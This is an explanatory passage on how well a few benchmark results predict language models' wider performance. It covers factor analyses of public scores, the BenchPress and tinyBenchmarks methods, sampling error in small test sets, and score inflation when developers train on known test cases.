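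More recent figures for standard benchmarks are higher. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, used scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs all the models itself under the same conditions. Across 96 model configurations (each a model at one setting, such as high reasoning effort) with scores on all 12 benchmarks, every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, and the first component explained 79.4% of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, but its data came from the same company, so the two results are only partly independent. Creative work seems to follow the same pattern. *AGC-Bench* (2026) reports that one factor explained 81.5% of the variance in 83 models' results across six creative domains.

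Other kinds of tasks have less in common. When *CogBattery* (2026) tested 54 models on tasks like those psychologists use to measure people's memory and attention, the first component explained only 39% of the variance, and a second dimension was needed. In multilingual tests, *DEPART* (2026) found that a model's strength did not carry over between mathematics, common sense and working out which person or thing a word refers to. So the first premise is well supported for the benchmarks developers usually report, but it would be risky to assume equally strong correlations for tasks unlike them.

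Researchers also disagree about the number of abilities. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon et al., 2025) found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks. The count depends partly on the statistical rule for deciding how many factors to keep, so it may be more useful to ask how much the extra factors improve predictions. Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted models' scores on it from the other eleven. For the four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work or multi-step tool use, the simple average of a model's other scores accounted for 77% of the variation, and three factors accounted for 81%. With a different family of prediction methods, which fitted these benchmarks less well, using several factors gave no advantage.

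### The BenchPress study

Two Microsoft researchers, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), tested the argument on a much larger table in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*. They collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks in areas including mathematics, coding, web search and images. Nobody has run every model on every benchmark, so only 2,604 of the table's 11,172 cells (23.3%) contain a score.

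To find out how many factors the table needs, the researchers hid some of the known scores and predicted them using one factor, then two, and so on. Two factors gave the smallest error. They also examined parts of the table with no missing scores, where two factors explained more than 90% of the variance. The second finding is weaker than it sounds because these complete parts are small. One has 13 benchmarks but only 6 models, and five factors can describe six models perfectly, whatever their scores.

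The first factor looks like general ability. All 133 benchmarks contribute to it in the same direction, and the strongest models score highest on it. The second factor separates models that are relatively better at coding and long documents from those that are relatively better at web search and competition mathematics, and it doesn't rank them by overall strength.

Their prediction method, BenchPress, begins by converting each percentage score $s$ to $\log\left(s/(100-s)\right)$. This spreads out scores near 0 and 100, where models otherwise bunch together. It then rescales the benchmarks so that they all have the same average and spread, and fits the known scores with the formula

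$$\hat{x}_{mb} = \mu + a_m + c_b + u_{m1}v_{b1} + u_{m2}v_{b2}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_m$ is how far model $m$ lies above or below it, and $c_b$ is the same for benchmark $b$. The two products adjust for models that are unusually good or bad at particular kinds of benchmark. The method then converts the results back into ordinary scores. The formula uses three numbers per model, $a_m$, $u_{m1}$ and $u_{m2}$, so "two factors" slightly understates what the predictions rely on.

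Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the rest. The median error was 4.6 points, compared with about 10 points for guessing each benchmark's average. On tables they built from two other public collections, the method's median error was just under 3 points, while guessing each benchmark's median was off by 4.1 points in one collection and 7.0 in the other.

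### Five benchmarks in place of 133

They then looked for the best small set by adding one benchmark at a time, always choosing the one that reduced the error most. The first five were:

- GPQA Diamond, 198 graduate-level science questions
- Humanity's Last Exam, 2,500 very hard academic questions
- Codeforces, a rating in competitive programming
- MMLU-Pro, about 12,000 questions on many academic subjects
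- ARC-AGI-1, 400 abstract visual puzzles

With these five scores, BenchPress predicted a model's public results with a median error of 3.93 points. A cheaper set kept GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro but replaced the other three with two mathematics tests and a coding test, and its error was 4.55 points. The best of all 53,130 possible sets of five cheap benchmarks had an error of 4.47 points, so many different sets probably work about as well.

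The median error of 3.93 makes the predictions look more accurate than they are, for two reasons. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the five benchmarks using the same table on which they measured the error, and they warn readers not to expect the same accuracy elsewhere. They also counted the five known scores as predictions with zero error. The average model has 31 scores. With five errors set to zero, the median of the 31 is only the 11th smallest of the 26 real errors, so more than half of the actual predictions have larger errors than the reported median.

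The study supports replacing 133 benchmarks with five, but those five contain more than 15,000 questions even without counting Codeforces, so it doesn't show that five prompts would be enough.

### Predicting newly released models

A company with a new model can compare it only with older ones. Zeng and Papailiopoulos imitated this situation for 27 models released between January and November 2025, from DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-5.1. For each one, they fitted BenchPress only to models released earlier, revealed a few randomly chosen scores of the new model, and predicted the rest. The typical error was 9.2 points with one score revealed, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

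The drop in error from one revealed score to five suggests that a small set of results helps place a new model. The figure for ten is much less informative because of the zeros. Grok 3 Beta had only 21 known scores, so revealing ten left 11 to predict. The median of ten zeros and 11 real errors is the smallest real error, so the 0.5 points reported for this model is the error of the best prediction in a typical run. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 79 known scores, so the zeros mattered less, and its error with ten scores revealed was 5.7 points.

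BenchPress predicted scores better when it could learn from fairly recent models than when it had only the oldest ones, so the relations between benchmarks seem to change over time. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also found that predictions were worse for models without a close counterpart in the table, and they list this first among the method's limitations. The limitation matters because new kinds of models are the ones whose scores people would most like to predict from a few tests.

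The researchers name several other limits. The public scores come from different testing conditions, and accurately predicting a bad benchmark's result doesn't make the benchmark any better. They did not test the method on fields such as robotics or speech. Two factors may no longer be enough as new models arrive. They also think predictable benchmarks are still worth running, because the results can show where a model fails or whether it has seen the questions before.

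### Factors appear only where models differ

Factor analysis finds differences within a group of models, so it can't find an ability that they all share or all lack, however much that ability matters to users. If every model in the first table had also scored 100 on a spelling test, or if they had all scored zero, spelling would add nothing to any factor. The ADeLe Team, which promotes its own system for rating AI abilities, makes this a central objection to the method. Human abilities have a fairly stable structure, but developers keep building models with new abilities, so last year's factors may leave out whatever distinguishes this year's models.

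The choice of models also affects how dominant general ability looks. Suppose that general ability contributes a variance of $G$ to every test score, and case-specific skill contributes $S$. The correlation between two tests is then

$$r = \frac{G}{G+S}.$$

In a group that ranges from tiny models to the best ones, $G$ might be nine times $S$, giving a correlation of 0.9. With 12 tests, the first component would then explain 91% of the variance. If we keep only the leading models, which are much closer in general ability, $G$ might equal $S$. The correlation would then fall to 0.5 and the first component's share to 54%, although the models themselves have not changed.

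Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, found this effect on three leaderboards by counting their "effective dimensions". If the components explain variances $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \ldots$, the number is

$$d = \frac{\left(\sum \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum \lambda_i^2}.$$

It equals 1 when one component explains everything, and it equals the number of tests when all components matter equally. Restricting the comparison to the better half of the models raised it on every leaderboard:

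| Leaderboard | Benchmarks | All models | Better half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM v2 | 6 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Extended Open LLM | 12 | 2.1 | 4.8 |
| LiveBench | 7 | 2.6 | 4.7 |

The LiveBench figure for the better half is based on only 19 models, but the other two are based on well over a hundred. A few tests can therefore be good at telling strong models from weak ones but much worse at telling strong models apart, which is usually what a buyer needs.

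Zeng and Papailiopoulos found a correlation of 0.99 in their table between GDPval, which tests professional work, and WideSearch, which tests gathering information from the web. Only five models, all leading ones, had scores on both tests, and those that were stronger overall did better on each. The researchers attribute the correlation to the choice of models and don't think one kind of work predicts the other.

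### Other reasons why scores move together

Improvement over time can produce a common factor by itself. Early models are bad at nearly everything and later ones are better at nearly everything, so tests with little else in common will correlate across several years of releases. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half of the variation in the leading factor. Removing the time trend reduced that factor's share of the benchmarks' shared variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the estimate is so uncertain that the data are consistent with no reduction. The trend also includes real progress, so it is useful for judging whether models are improving, but not for choosing between two models released in the same month.

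Krakauer points to two more causes. Developers train their models on overlapping internet text and work to raise scores on known benchmarks. Suppose a laboratory prepares its next model for ten famous benchmarks and all ten scores rise by 15 points. If other laboratories do this to different degrees, the ten benchmarks will correlate strongly, and any five will predict the other five well. Results on unfamiliar tasks may not have improved, so predictions within the table can be accurate even when the table is a poor guide to anything outside it. Zeng and Papailiopoulos mention work by Zhang and colleagues that links their second factor to how much a model trained on the kind of task in a benchmark.

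The published scores are also a selection. Many in the BenchPress table come from the models' own developers, though the paper is inconsistent about the share, giving about half in one place and about four in five in another. Developers decide which results to announce and may leave out the embarrassing ones. Zeng and Papailiopoulos could check their predictions only against published scores. If the missing scores are generally worse than the published ones, the predictions for them will tend to be too high, and the reported error doesn't measure this bias.

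The benchmarks also correlated strongly in Zhu's scores, which came from one company that tested all the models in the same way. Selective reporting by developers can't explain that result.

They can also reply that prediction doesn't require a single underlying ability. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that a general factor can arise when each test draws on many small skills and different tests happen to share some of them. In that case, a few tests would still predict the rest. This reply works as long as whatever causes the correlations stays the same. If developers began to prepare specifically for the five benchmarks that others use to predict the rest, past correlations would no longer be a reliable guide.

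### When the error is larger than the gap

A typical error of four or five points is small enough to predict whether a model will score 30 or 70, but too large to rank the leading models. In *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, Amin (2026) compared 34 models on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. The top five scored within 1.3 points of each other, less than a third of that error.

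Amin's data also show that a fairly high correlation may allow only rough predictions. Coding and science scores had a correlation of 0.72, but a model's coding score alone predicted its science score only to within about 16 points either way, with 95% confidence. Some of the prediction error came from consistent differences between developers. Google's models were better at science than expected from their coding scores, while Anthropic's were better at coding than expected from their science scores.

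BenchPress does better because it combines several scores, but its predictions are still quite uncertain, with 90% prediction intervals about 27 points wide. Zeng and Papailiopoulos argue that many decisions don't need more precision. When two models' true scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points, BenchPress ranked them correctly 92.1% of the time, compared with 83.8% across all pairs, including near-ties. They can also estimate which predictions are most reliable, and for the fifth rated most reliable, the median error was 1.83 points. A developer could use the method to decide which benchmarks are worth running.

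A small set of tests is less suitable for identifying the best model. In 500 trials, Wang randomly split 12 benchmarks into two sets of six and compared how 148 relatively strong models ranked on each set. In 92% of the trials, a different model ranked first on each set.

### Predicting tasks that a model has not attempted

The best evidence that a few results can predict performance on unseen tasks comes from a study that considers several abilities instead of one. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) ran 65 models on 109,564 questions from 163 tasks, all with the same software. This avoids the missing results and inconsistent testing conditions found in public scores.

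Their method builds on item response theory, which test designers use to estimate people's abilities from individual answers. In its basic form, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(\theta - \delta)}},$$

where $\theta$ is the model's ability, $\delta$ is the question's difficulty and $\alpha$ is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. If ability equals difficulty, the probability is one half. Krumdick and colleagues replaced the single ability with a general one plus a weighted sum of others, so that a coding question and a law question can draw on different strengths.

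They fitted the method to 55 models, tested it on the other ten, and repeated this with 20 random divisions of the models. For each new model, the method picked 16 questions one by one to suit that model. From the answers, it predicted the model's scores on 112 other tasks with an average error below 7 points. With 128 questions, the error fell below 6. The version with several abilities predicted the unseen tasks better than the version with one.

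This result strongly supports the argument, because the method used none of the new model's answers on those 112 tasks. But the other 55 models had already attempted them, and their answers showed how hard each question was and which abilities it needed. The result doesn't extend to a task that no model has tried. Because the models were divided at random, the method could also learn from models newer than the one it was predicting. Predicting next year's models from this year's would be harder. The main analysis left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, although a preliminary check suggested that the results apply to them too.

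The ADeLe Team's alternative is meant to work for entirely new tasks. The team defined 18 abilities in advance, such as attention, reasoning and knowledge of particular sciences. The method rates how much of each ability a question demands and compares these demands with a profile of the model's abilities, so it doesn't need other models' answers to the question. The team tried the method on 15 models, using questions from tasks held back for testing. Given one question that a model answered correctly and one that it got wrong, the method gave the first a higher chance of success between 73% and 85% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing.

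## How small a set of cases can be before it misleads

The BenchPress study replaced 133 benchmarks with five, but those five contained more than 15,000 questions. Ten problems provide much less evidence about a model, even if they were picked at random and no developer has prepared for them.

### How much luck ten cases leave

Suppose a tester draws ten cases at random from a large population and a model passes seven. Its score is 70%, but true pass rates from about 40% to 89% fit that result with 95% confidence. A model at the bottom of this range fails more often than it succeeds, while one at the top fails about one time in nine. The range narrows slowly as the tester adds cases:

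| Result | True pass rates that fit |
|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 40% to 89% |
| 70 of 100 | 60% to 78% |
| 700 of 1,000 | 67% to 73% |

If the true pass rate is $p$ and the tester draws $n$ cases, the standard error of the score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Because $n$ is under a square root, halving the error takes four times as many cases. The size of the population hardly matters. A hundred questions drawn from a benchmark of 14,000 give almost exactly the same error as a hundred drawn from an unlimited supply. Rare failures are even harder to measure because a small set may contain none.

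When two models take the same cases, some of the error cancels, because an easy set raises both scores. Only the cases on which the models differ affect the comparison. If Model A passes seven of ten cases and Model B passes five of those seven and no others, they differ on just two. When two equally good models differ on two cases, there is a one-in-four chance that both cases favour A.

### Why repeating a prompt doesn't help much

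Most language models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can succeed on one run and fail on the next. A tester who runs one prompt 1,000 times can closely estimate how often the model succeeds on it, but has still tested only one prompt.

Imagine a model that succeeds 90% of the time on half of all prompts and 10% of the time on the other half, so its true overall rate is 50%. A thousand runs of one prompt will give a score near 90% or near 10%, and never near 50%. For $n$ random prompts with $r$ runs each, the variance of the score is

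$$\frac{B}{n} + \frac{W}{nr},$$

where $B$ measures how much the chance of success varies between prompts and $W$ measures the variation between runs of the same prompt. More runs shrink only the $W$ term. In this example $B$ is 0.16 and $W$ is 0.09, which gives very different errors for the same 1,000 runs:

| Test | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 1 prompt, 1,000 runs | 40 points |
| 10 prompts, 100 runs each | 13 points |
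| 1,000 prompts, 1 run each | 1.6 points |

Ten prompts with a single run each would have had an error of 16 points, so the other 990 runs on those prompts reduced the error by only 3 points. Repeated runs are still the right test for someone who cares about one particular prompt, such as a company that sends the same instruction to a model all day and needs to know how often the model fails on it.

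### Anchor Points

Random cases are wasteful if many of them give the same information. Researchers have therefore tried to pick a few questions from a benchmark that can stand for thousands. They rely on the same kind of correlation that links whole benchmarks, but between single questions. Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2023), in *Anchor Points*, proposed the following method for questions with a fixed list of possible answers:

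1. Run at least ten earlier models on every question and record the probability each model gives to the correct answer.
2. For each pair of questions, calculate how strongly these probabilities correlate across the models.
3. Sort the questions into groups around central questions, so that each question correlates as strongly as possible with the centre of its group. These centres are the anchor points.
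4. Run a new model on the anchor points only, and weight each result by the size of its group.

Suppose 100 questions fall into groups of 50, 30 and 20, and a new model gives the correct answers to the three anchor points probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. Its estimated score is

$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.67.$$

Sorting the questions by topic would often produce different groups from the method's. Vivek and colleagues tried the method on six subjects from MMLU, a benchmark of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. High school physics and college physics shared more vocabulary than any other pair of these subjects, yet models' results on the two often weren't correlated.

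Using 87 combinations of models and prompts, Vivek and colleagues reported that ranking models with 1 to 30 anchor points was more accurate than ranking them with random questions in 29 of 30 settings. They offered the method as a quick check during development, not as a replacement for full benchmarks. They also found a small region of unusual questions that the anchor points represented poorly, no matter how many they used. A set like this can therefore estimate a model's average performance well but miss the unusual cases where the model fails.

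### Item response theory and tinyBenchmarks

Anchor Points needs each model's probabilities, which some developers don't release, and its groups can reflect accidental patterns in the earlier results. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) instead uses item response theory, which Krumdick and colleagues also built on. This method estimates each question's difficulty, $\delta$, from earlier models' results, since a question that few of them solved must be hard. It then estimates a new model's ability, $\theta$, by finding the value that makes the model's actual answers most probable.

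Suppose three questions have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 and separate strong models from weak ones equally sharply ($\alpha = 1$). A new model gets the two easier ones right and the hardest one wrong. In this simple case, the best estimate of its ability is the value at which the expected number of correct answers is two. That value is $\theta = 0.8$, where the theory's formula gives chances of 86%, 69% and 45% of answering the three questions correctly, which add up to 2.0. The same formula then predicts the model's results on questions it was not given, such as a 94% chance of success at difficulty −2 and a 23% chance at difficulty 2. Averaging such predictions over a whole benchmark gives an estimated score.

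An ability estimate that accounts for the difficulty of each question corrects for an unusually easy or hard set, which a raw score can't do. Two correct answers out of three hard questions lead to a higher estimate than two out of three easy ones.

Maia Polo and colleagues used a version with several abilities per model. They fitted it to the public results of earlier models, then grouped questions that had similar difficulty and needed similar abilities. From each group they kept the question nearest the centre. After a new model answers these questions, the method makes two estimates of its full score. One is an average of the actual results, weighted by group size. The other uses the fitted formula to fill in the answers to all the questions nobody asked. The final estimate mixes the two and gives the weighted average a share of

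$$\lambda = \frac{b^2}{v + b^2},$$

where $v$ is the variance of the weighted average and $b$ is the typical bias of the formula's predictions. With few questions, $v$ is large and the estimate leans on the formula. With many, it leans on the actual answers.

Maia Polo and colleagues reported in 2024 that 100 selected questions could predict a model's score on all 14,000 in MMLU with an average error of about 2 points. A random sample of 100 would be off by about 4 points on average for a model that gets 60% right. They found similar accuracy when they fitted the method to older models and tested it on more recent ones. But they expected larger errors for models that fail easy questions while solving hard ones, and after a rapid rise in ability. They recommended updating the questions regularly with results from newer models.

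### The smallest gap that a small set can detect

People often use a test to decide which of two models is better, and a small set's average error doesn't show how well it does that. If the set overstates both models' scores by 5 points, it still ranks them correctly. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, measured ranking directly. They sorted all pairs of models by the gap between their scores on the full benchmark, then checked how often the small set put the better model ahead. The minimum detectable ability difference is the smallest gap at which the small set ranks at least 80% of pairs correctly. If it is 10 points, the small set can't reliably rank two models that are 6 points apart.

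The 80% threshold is fairly lenient, since it allows one comparison in five to be wrong, but ten questions rarely met it for models of similar strength. The best method, usually Anchor Points, needed a gap between models of at least 3 points on MMLU, 3.5 on MMLU-Pro, 6 on BIG-Bench Hard (a set of varied reasoning tasks), and 6.5 on GPQA. Other methods needed much larger gaps. On MMLU, ten questions chosen by the tinyBenchmarks method needed a gap of 12.5 points, and ten random ones needed 20.

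Rankings based on 25 questions were most clearly unreliable for models of the same size. Yauney and colleagues compared 32 similar models on MMLU-Pro, and 51% of the pairs were no more than 5 points apart. No method could reliably rank those pairs with so few questions.

At about 250 questions, random choice caught up with the other methods on the three larger benchmarks, and every method could detect gaps of 2 points or less. With 500 MMLU questions, the smallest gap that tinyBenchmarks and random choice could detect was 2 points, and Anchor Points was no longer the best method. When Anchor Points picked 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, 47% of its groups contained a single question, while the largest tenth of the groups held half the benchmark, so the few anchor points in those large groups had to represent a very large number of questions.

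A rough calculation shows why close comparisons take so many random questions. Suppose two models differ on a share $d$ of the questions and their true scores differ by $\Delta$. When $\Delta$ is small, the standard error of the measured gap is about $\sqrt{d/n}$. The better model comes out ahead 80% of the time if the true gap is about 0.84 standard errors, which requires

$$n \approx \frac{0.7\,d}{\Delta^2}.$$

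If the models differ on 30% of the questions, the tester needs about 85 questions to detect a gap of 5 points, 530 for 2 points and 2,100 for 1 point.

The exact thresholds may not apply to today's leading models. Yauney and colleagues used older open models from public leaderboards, and none scored above 59% on MMLU-Pro. Current models answer many of these questions correctly, so fewer questions distinguish one model from another.

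### When a new model is better than all the old ones

Anchor Points and tinyBenchmarks both use earlier models' results. To see how much this matters, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested 11 methods on 19 benchmarks. Each method predicted a new model's full score from 50 of that model's answers. The simplest averaged the model's scores on 50 random questions. Another also chose the questions at random, but made its prediction with a regression fitted to earlier models' results.

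When the researchers divided the models at random into old and new, the regression cut the average error of a plain random sample by 37%. It also beat most methods that selected questions carefully. Searching through 10,000 random sets for the best one improved the result only slightly more. This suggests that most of the benefit comes from learning how answers relate to the full score rather than from choosing the questions.

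Zhang and colleagues then used the weakest half of the models as the old ones and the best 30% as the new ones. This is closer to what happens when a laboratory releases its best model yet. The average errors, in percentage points, changed a great deal:

| Method | New models similar to old, 50 questions | New models better than old, 50 questions | New models better than old, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
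| Plain random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Random sample with regression | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Anchor Points (weighted average) | 4.9 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| tinyBenchmarks (mixed estimate) | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Corrected prediction | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

Suppose, for example, that all the old models pass the same 30 questions of a 100-question benchmark and fail the same 50. They differ only on the other 20, so their scores lie between 30 and 50. A method that selects informative questions will choose from those 20, because the rest don't separate the old models. Regression on a random set has much the same effect, because it gives no weight to questions on which all the old models had the same result. The predicted score is then 30 plus the estimated number of those 20 questions that the new model passes. If the new model passes 85 questions, including all 20, its predicted score is only 50.

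Grouping the questions leads to a different error. The 50 questions that every old model failed look alike in the old results, so one may have to represent all 50. The new model passes 35 of them, but its estimated score will be 100 if it passes the chosen question and 50 if it doesn't. Item response theory can't solve this either, because the old results don't show which of the 50 are slightly too hard for the old models and which are far too hard. About half the questions in a simple random sample will come from these 50, and each counts equally, so the sample can reflect the improvement.

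More answers from the new model therefore reduced the regression's error very little, while they cut the error of a plain random sample by more than half. The corrected prediction in the table avoids the worst errors by combining the two approaches. It uses old models' results to predict every answer, then raises or lowers the total by how much better or worse the new model did than predicted on a random sample of questions. With 50 questions, this beat a plain random sample on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, but with 200 the advantage had almost disappeared.

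Zhang and colleagues also write that a plain random sample beats every method if it is twice as large. Their averages don't fully support this, at least when old and new models are similar. A random sample of 100 questions had an error of 3.3 points, while the best method had an error of 2.7 points with 50 questions.

Even a carefully selected small set of questions can still misjudge the best and worst models. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) choose questions that are closely related to the full score but overlap little with one another. With results from 30 earlier models and 5% of the questions, their method predicted scores better than Anchor Points and tinyBenchmarks. But it favoured questions of medium difficulty, and tended to underestimate the best models and overestimate the worst. They advise against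 using such a set for a model much better or worse than the earlier ones, since that model may pass or fail every question.

Questions can also be chosen without results from earlier models. In *Scales++*, Bean, Seedat and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate how much each question demands of 16 skills and kinds of knowledge, then used those ratings to pick a varied set. With 0.5% of the questions in a collection of six benchmarks, they predicted full scores with an average error of 2.9 points. Their method doesn't assume that new models will fail on the same questions as old ones.

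### The occasional bad draw

A single plain random sample can be unrepresentative by chance. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem on 70 benchmarks. On the 44 text benchmarks, a random 2% of the questions gave an average error of 7.4 points, about the same as tinyBenchmarks (7.5) and Anchor Points (7.7). With 20%, the average errors were 2.1 points for random choice, 2.3 for tinyBenchmarks and 6.4 for Anchor Points. But a few of the random sets had errors much larger than these averages.

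The bad draws affect many models at once, because models tend to find the same questions hard. If a set happens to contain too many easy questions, nearly every score will be too high. Ling and colleagues show that, for $M$ models whose results on single questions have a correlation of $\rho$, the error in their average score is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}}.$$

Adding models shrinks only the term containing $M$. With a correlation of 0.25, the error never falls below half its value for one model. Someone who tests fifty models on the same ten prompts will therefore get fifty scores with much the same bias, and agreement among those scores is no evidence that the prompts are representative.

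To reduce this risk, Ling and colleagues run a few cheap models on a large pool of questions, draw many random sets from the pool, and keep the set on which those models' scores come closest to their scores on the whole pool. This resembles Yates's proposal for improving a random sample. On the text benchmarks, the method reduced the average error across all the set sizes they tried from 3.5 points to 2.9.

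Evidence is mixed on whether choosing prompts for variety alone works better than choosing them at random. *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs* (2026) describes a method that removes prompts with similar meanings. Its sets covered the benchmark's categories more evenly than at least 92% of random sets of the same size, but on average they reproduced the full ranking of models no better than random sets did. *Coresets Before Score Sets* (2026) describes a different selection method that did beat random choice, at every size from 70 to 200 prompts. Random choice is therefore a strong baseline, though a good selection method can sometimes improve on it.

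### Rankings survive better than scores

An error that raises or lowers all scores together leaves their order unchanged. This is especially useful when comparing AI agents, which are models connected to software that lets them use tools and carry out multi-step tasks. Testing agents is expensive, and their benchmarks often already contain fewer than 100 tasks. Results also depend on the scaffold, the software around the model that manages its tools and memory.

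*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) studies smaller test sets for eight agent benchmarks and proposes keeping only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents passed. If a share $p$ of agents pass a task, its value for telling agents apart is roughly proportional to $p(1-p)$, so a task that half the agents pass is about five times as informative as one that only 5% pass. The rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks on the seven benchmarks with enough tasks of medium difficulty.

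Ndzomga measured how well various small sets reproduced the order of the agents, using a rank correlation that equals 1 when two orders are identical. He also measured how much of the variation in full scores the sets could predict. With the best selection method for each benchmark, the rank correlation was between 0.90 and 0.96 in every kind of test. The sets predicted 90% of the variation in the easiest kind, but only 65% for agents with an unfamiliar scaffold and 54% when he held out a random fifth of the agents. These figures are somewhat higher than one could expect in practice, because nobody knows in advance which selection method will work best. Averaged over all methods, the rank correlations were between 0.85 and 0.91, and still varied much less between kinds of test than the score predictions did.

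Sets of only the hardest tasks made a particularly poor test, with an average rank correlation of 0.64, because nearly every agent failed them. Random sets did well on average, but the worst had a correlation of only 0.54 on the benchmarks in the main comparison. This is stronger evidence for choosing tasks deliberately than Yauney and colleagues found, probably in part because many of these sets contained only 14 to 40 tasks.

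Ndzomga's rule can hide failures on easy tasks because it drops those that more than 70% of agents passed. A new agent could become worse at such tasks without losing any points, like the successor to Model B in the office example.

The selected tasks also go out of date. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) reports that most changes in task difficulty between models came from newer models solving tasks that older ones had failed. Tasks of medium difficulty then become easy and stop separating the best agents. Ndzomga recommends rerunning the full benchmark after a large jump in ability, and reporting only rankings from the smaller set unless a regression has corrected the absolute scores.

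### Using what the answers contain

All the methods so far use only an answer's score or the probability a model gave the correct choice. A newer approach also uses the text of the answer, which may show which earlier models the new one resembles. In *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) convert questions and answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. They compare how models answered similar questions, find the five earlier models most like the new one, and predict the new model's score from theirs.

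The new method helps most when there is little other data. With one question from each of 18 tasks, its average error in a task's score was 13.7 points, compared with 29.2 for the raw result. With eight questions per task, the raw result had the smaller error, 9.2 points against 10.9, but combining the two reduced the error to 7.3. On a second collection of 16 tasks, the new method was still more accurate than the raw result with eight questions per task. Helm and colleagues left out all models from the new model's developer, which made the predictions harder.

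A single answer can therefore be more informative than its mark, provided that the evaluator can compare it with many earlier models' answers and scores, which someone with one favourite prompt usually doesn't have. The method also underestimates any model that is better than all the earlier ones, because its estimate is an average of five earlier models' scores and can't be higher than the best of the five.

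## How preparing for known cases breaks their link to the rest

People who choose a small set of cases usually look for ones whose results have matched the results on the rest in earlier models. Developers who know which cases were chosen can break this link by training a model on them directly. The model may then pass those cases without becoming much better at anything else.

A model's result on a chosen case has three parts:

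$$x = g + s + p.$$

$g$ is the model's general ability, $s$ is its case-specific skill, and $p$ is what preparation adds. Preparation means anything a developer does to raise results on known cases or close copies of them. Some preparation also makes the model better at other tasks. That gain counts toward $g$, so $p$ includes only the gain limited to the known cases.

Only $g$ carries information about the rest of the population. Oddities in a model's training data can make it unusually good at some cases and unusually bad at others, but these differences mostly cancel out over a large population. Preparation doesn't cancel out, because developers use it only to raise results, and only on the cases that people look at. Someone who sees a high $x$ can't tell which of the three parts is high.

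### Ten known cases out of 1,000

Suppose a model passes half of a population of 1,000 cases. It also passes half of the ten cases that its developer knows, so the ten are an accurate guide. The developer then has the model practise those ten until it passes 90% of them. The practice helps a little elsewhere, and the pass rate on the other 990 rises to 52%. The pass rate for the whole population is now

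$$\frac{10 \times 90\% + 990 \times 52\%}{1{,}000} \approx 52.4\%,$$

so the ten cases overstate it by about 38 points. This overstatement is called score inflation. The model has improved, but someone who follows the ten cases will see a gain of 40 points where the true gain is 2.4. The failure rate is even further off in relative terms: 10% on the ten cases, and nearly 48% in the population.

Transfer is the share of the gain on the prepared cases that also appears on the rest. Here it is 2 points out of 40, or 5%. If the known cases make up a share $f$ of the population, their results rise by $d$ points and the transfer is $t$, then cases that were accurate before will overstate the population by

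$$d\,(1-f)(1-t).$$

With ten cases out of 1,000, $1-f$ is 0.99, so the inflation depends almost entirely on $d$ and $t$. Raising the transfer to 50% would cut the inflation from 38 points to about 20. Revealing and practising another ten cases would hardly change it.

### What preparation does to a ranking

Preparation can also distort the ranking of models. Suppose that general ability has a variance of 1 across models and case-specific skill has a variance of 0.25. If no developer prepares, the correlation between a model's result and its general ability is

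$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 0.25}} \approx 0.89.$$

Now suppose developers prepare by different amounts, unrelated to how good their models are, and that this adds a variance of 1. The correlation falls to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 0.25 + 1}} \approx 0.67.$$

If all three parts follow bell curves, the case ranks two randomly chosen models correctly 85% of the time before preparation and 73% after. If every developer prepares equally, $p$ is the same for every model. Every score is then too high, but the correlation stays at 0.89 and the ranking doesn't change. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) recommends deliberately preparing every model equally before testing, because released models differ in how well prepared they are for any given test.

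The correlation between result and ability also depends on who prepares most. If developers of weaker models prepare harder, so that preparation and ability correlate at −0.5, it drops to 0.45. If developers of stronger models prepare harder, so that preparation and ability correlate at +0.5, it is 0.83, not much worse than with no preparation.

The economics paper *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models a general version of this problem. People in the model differ both in what they would do if nobody were judging them and in how easily they can improve on it for show. As the stakes rise, their actions reveal more about their skill at gaming and less about their natural behaviour. In the example above, if higher stakes increase the variance of preparation from 1 to 4, the result's correlation with general ability falls from 0.67 to 0.44, while its correlation with preparation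 rises from 0.67 to 0.87. The paper also shows that letting more observers see the actions can make those actions less informative for the people who were already watching. A test prompt that works well for one blogger's readers may therefore stop working once the whole industry follows it.

### Five kinds of preparation

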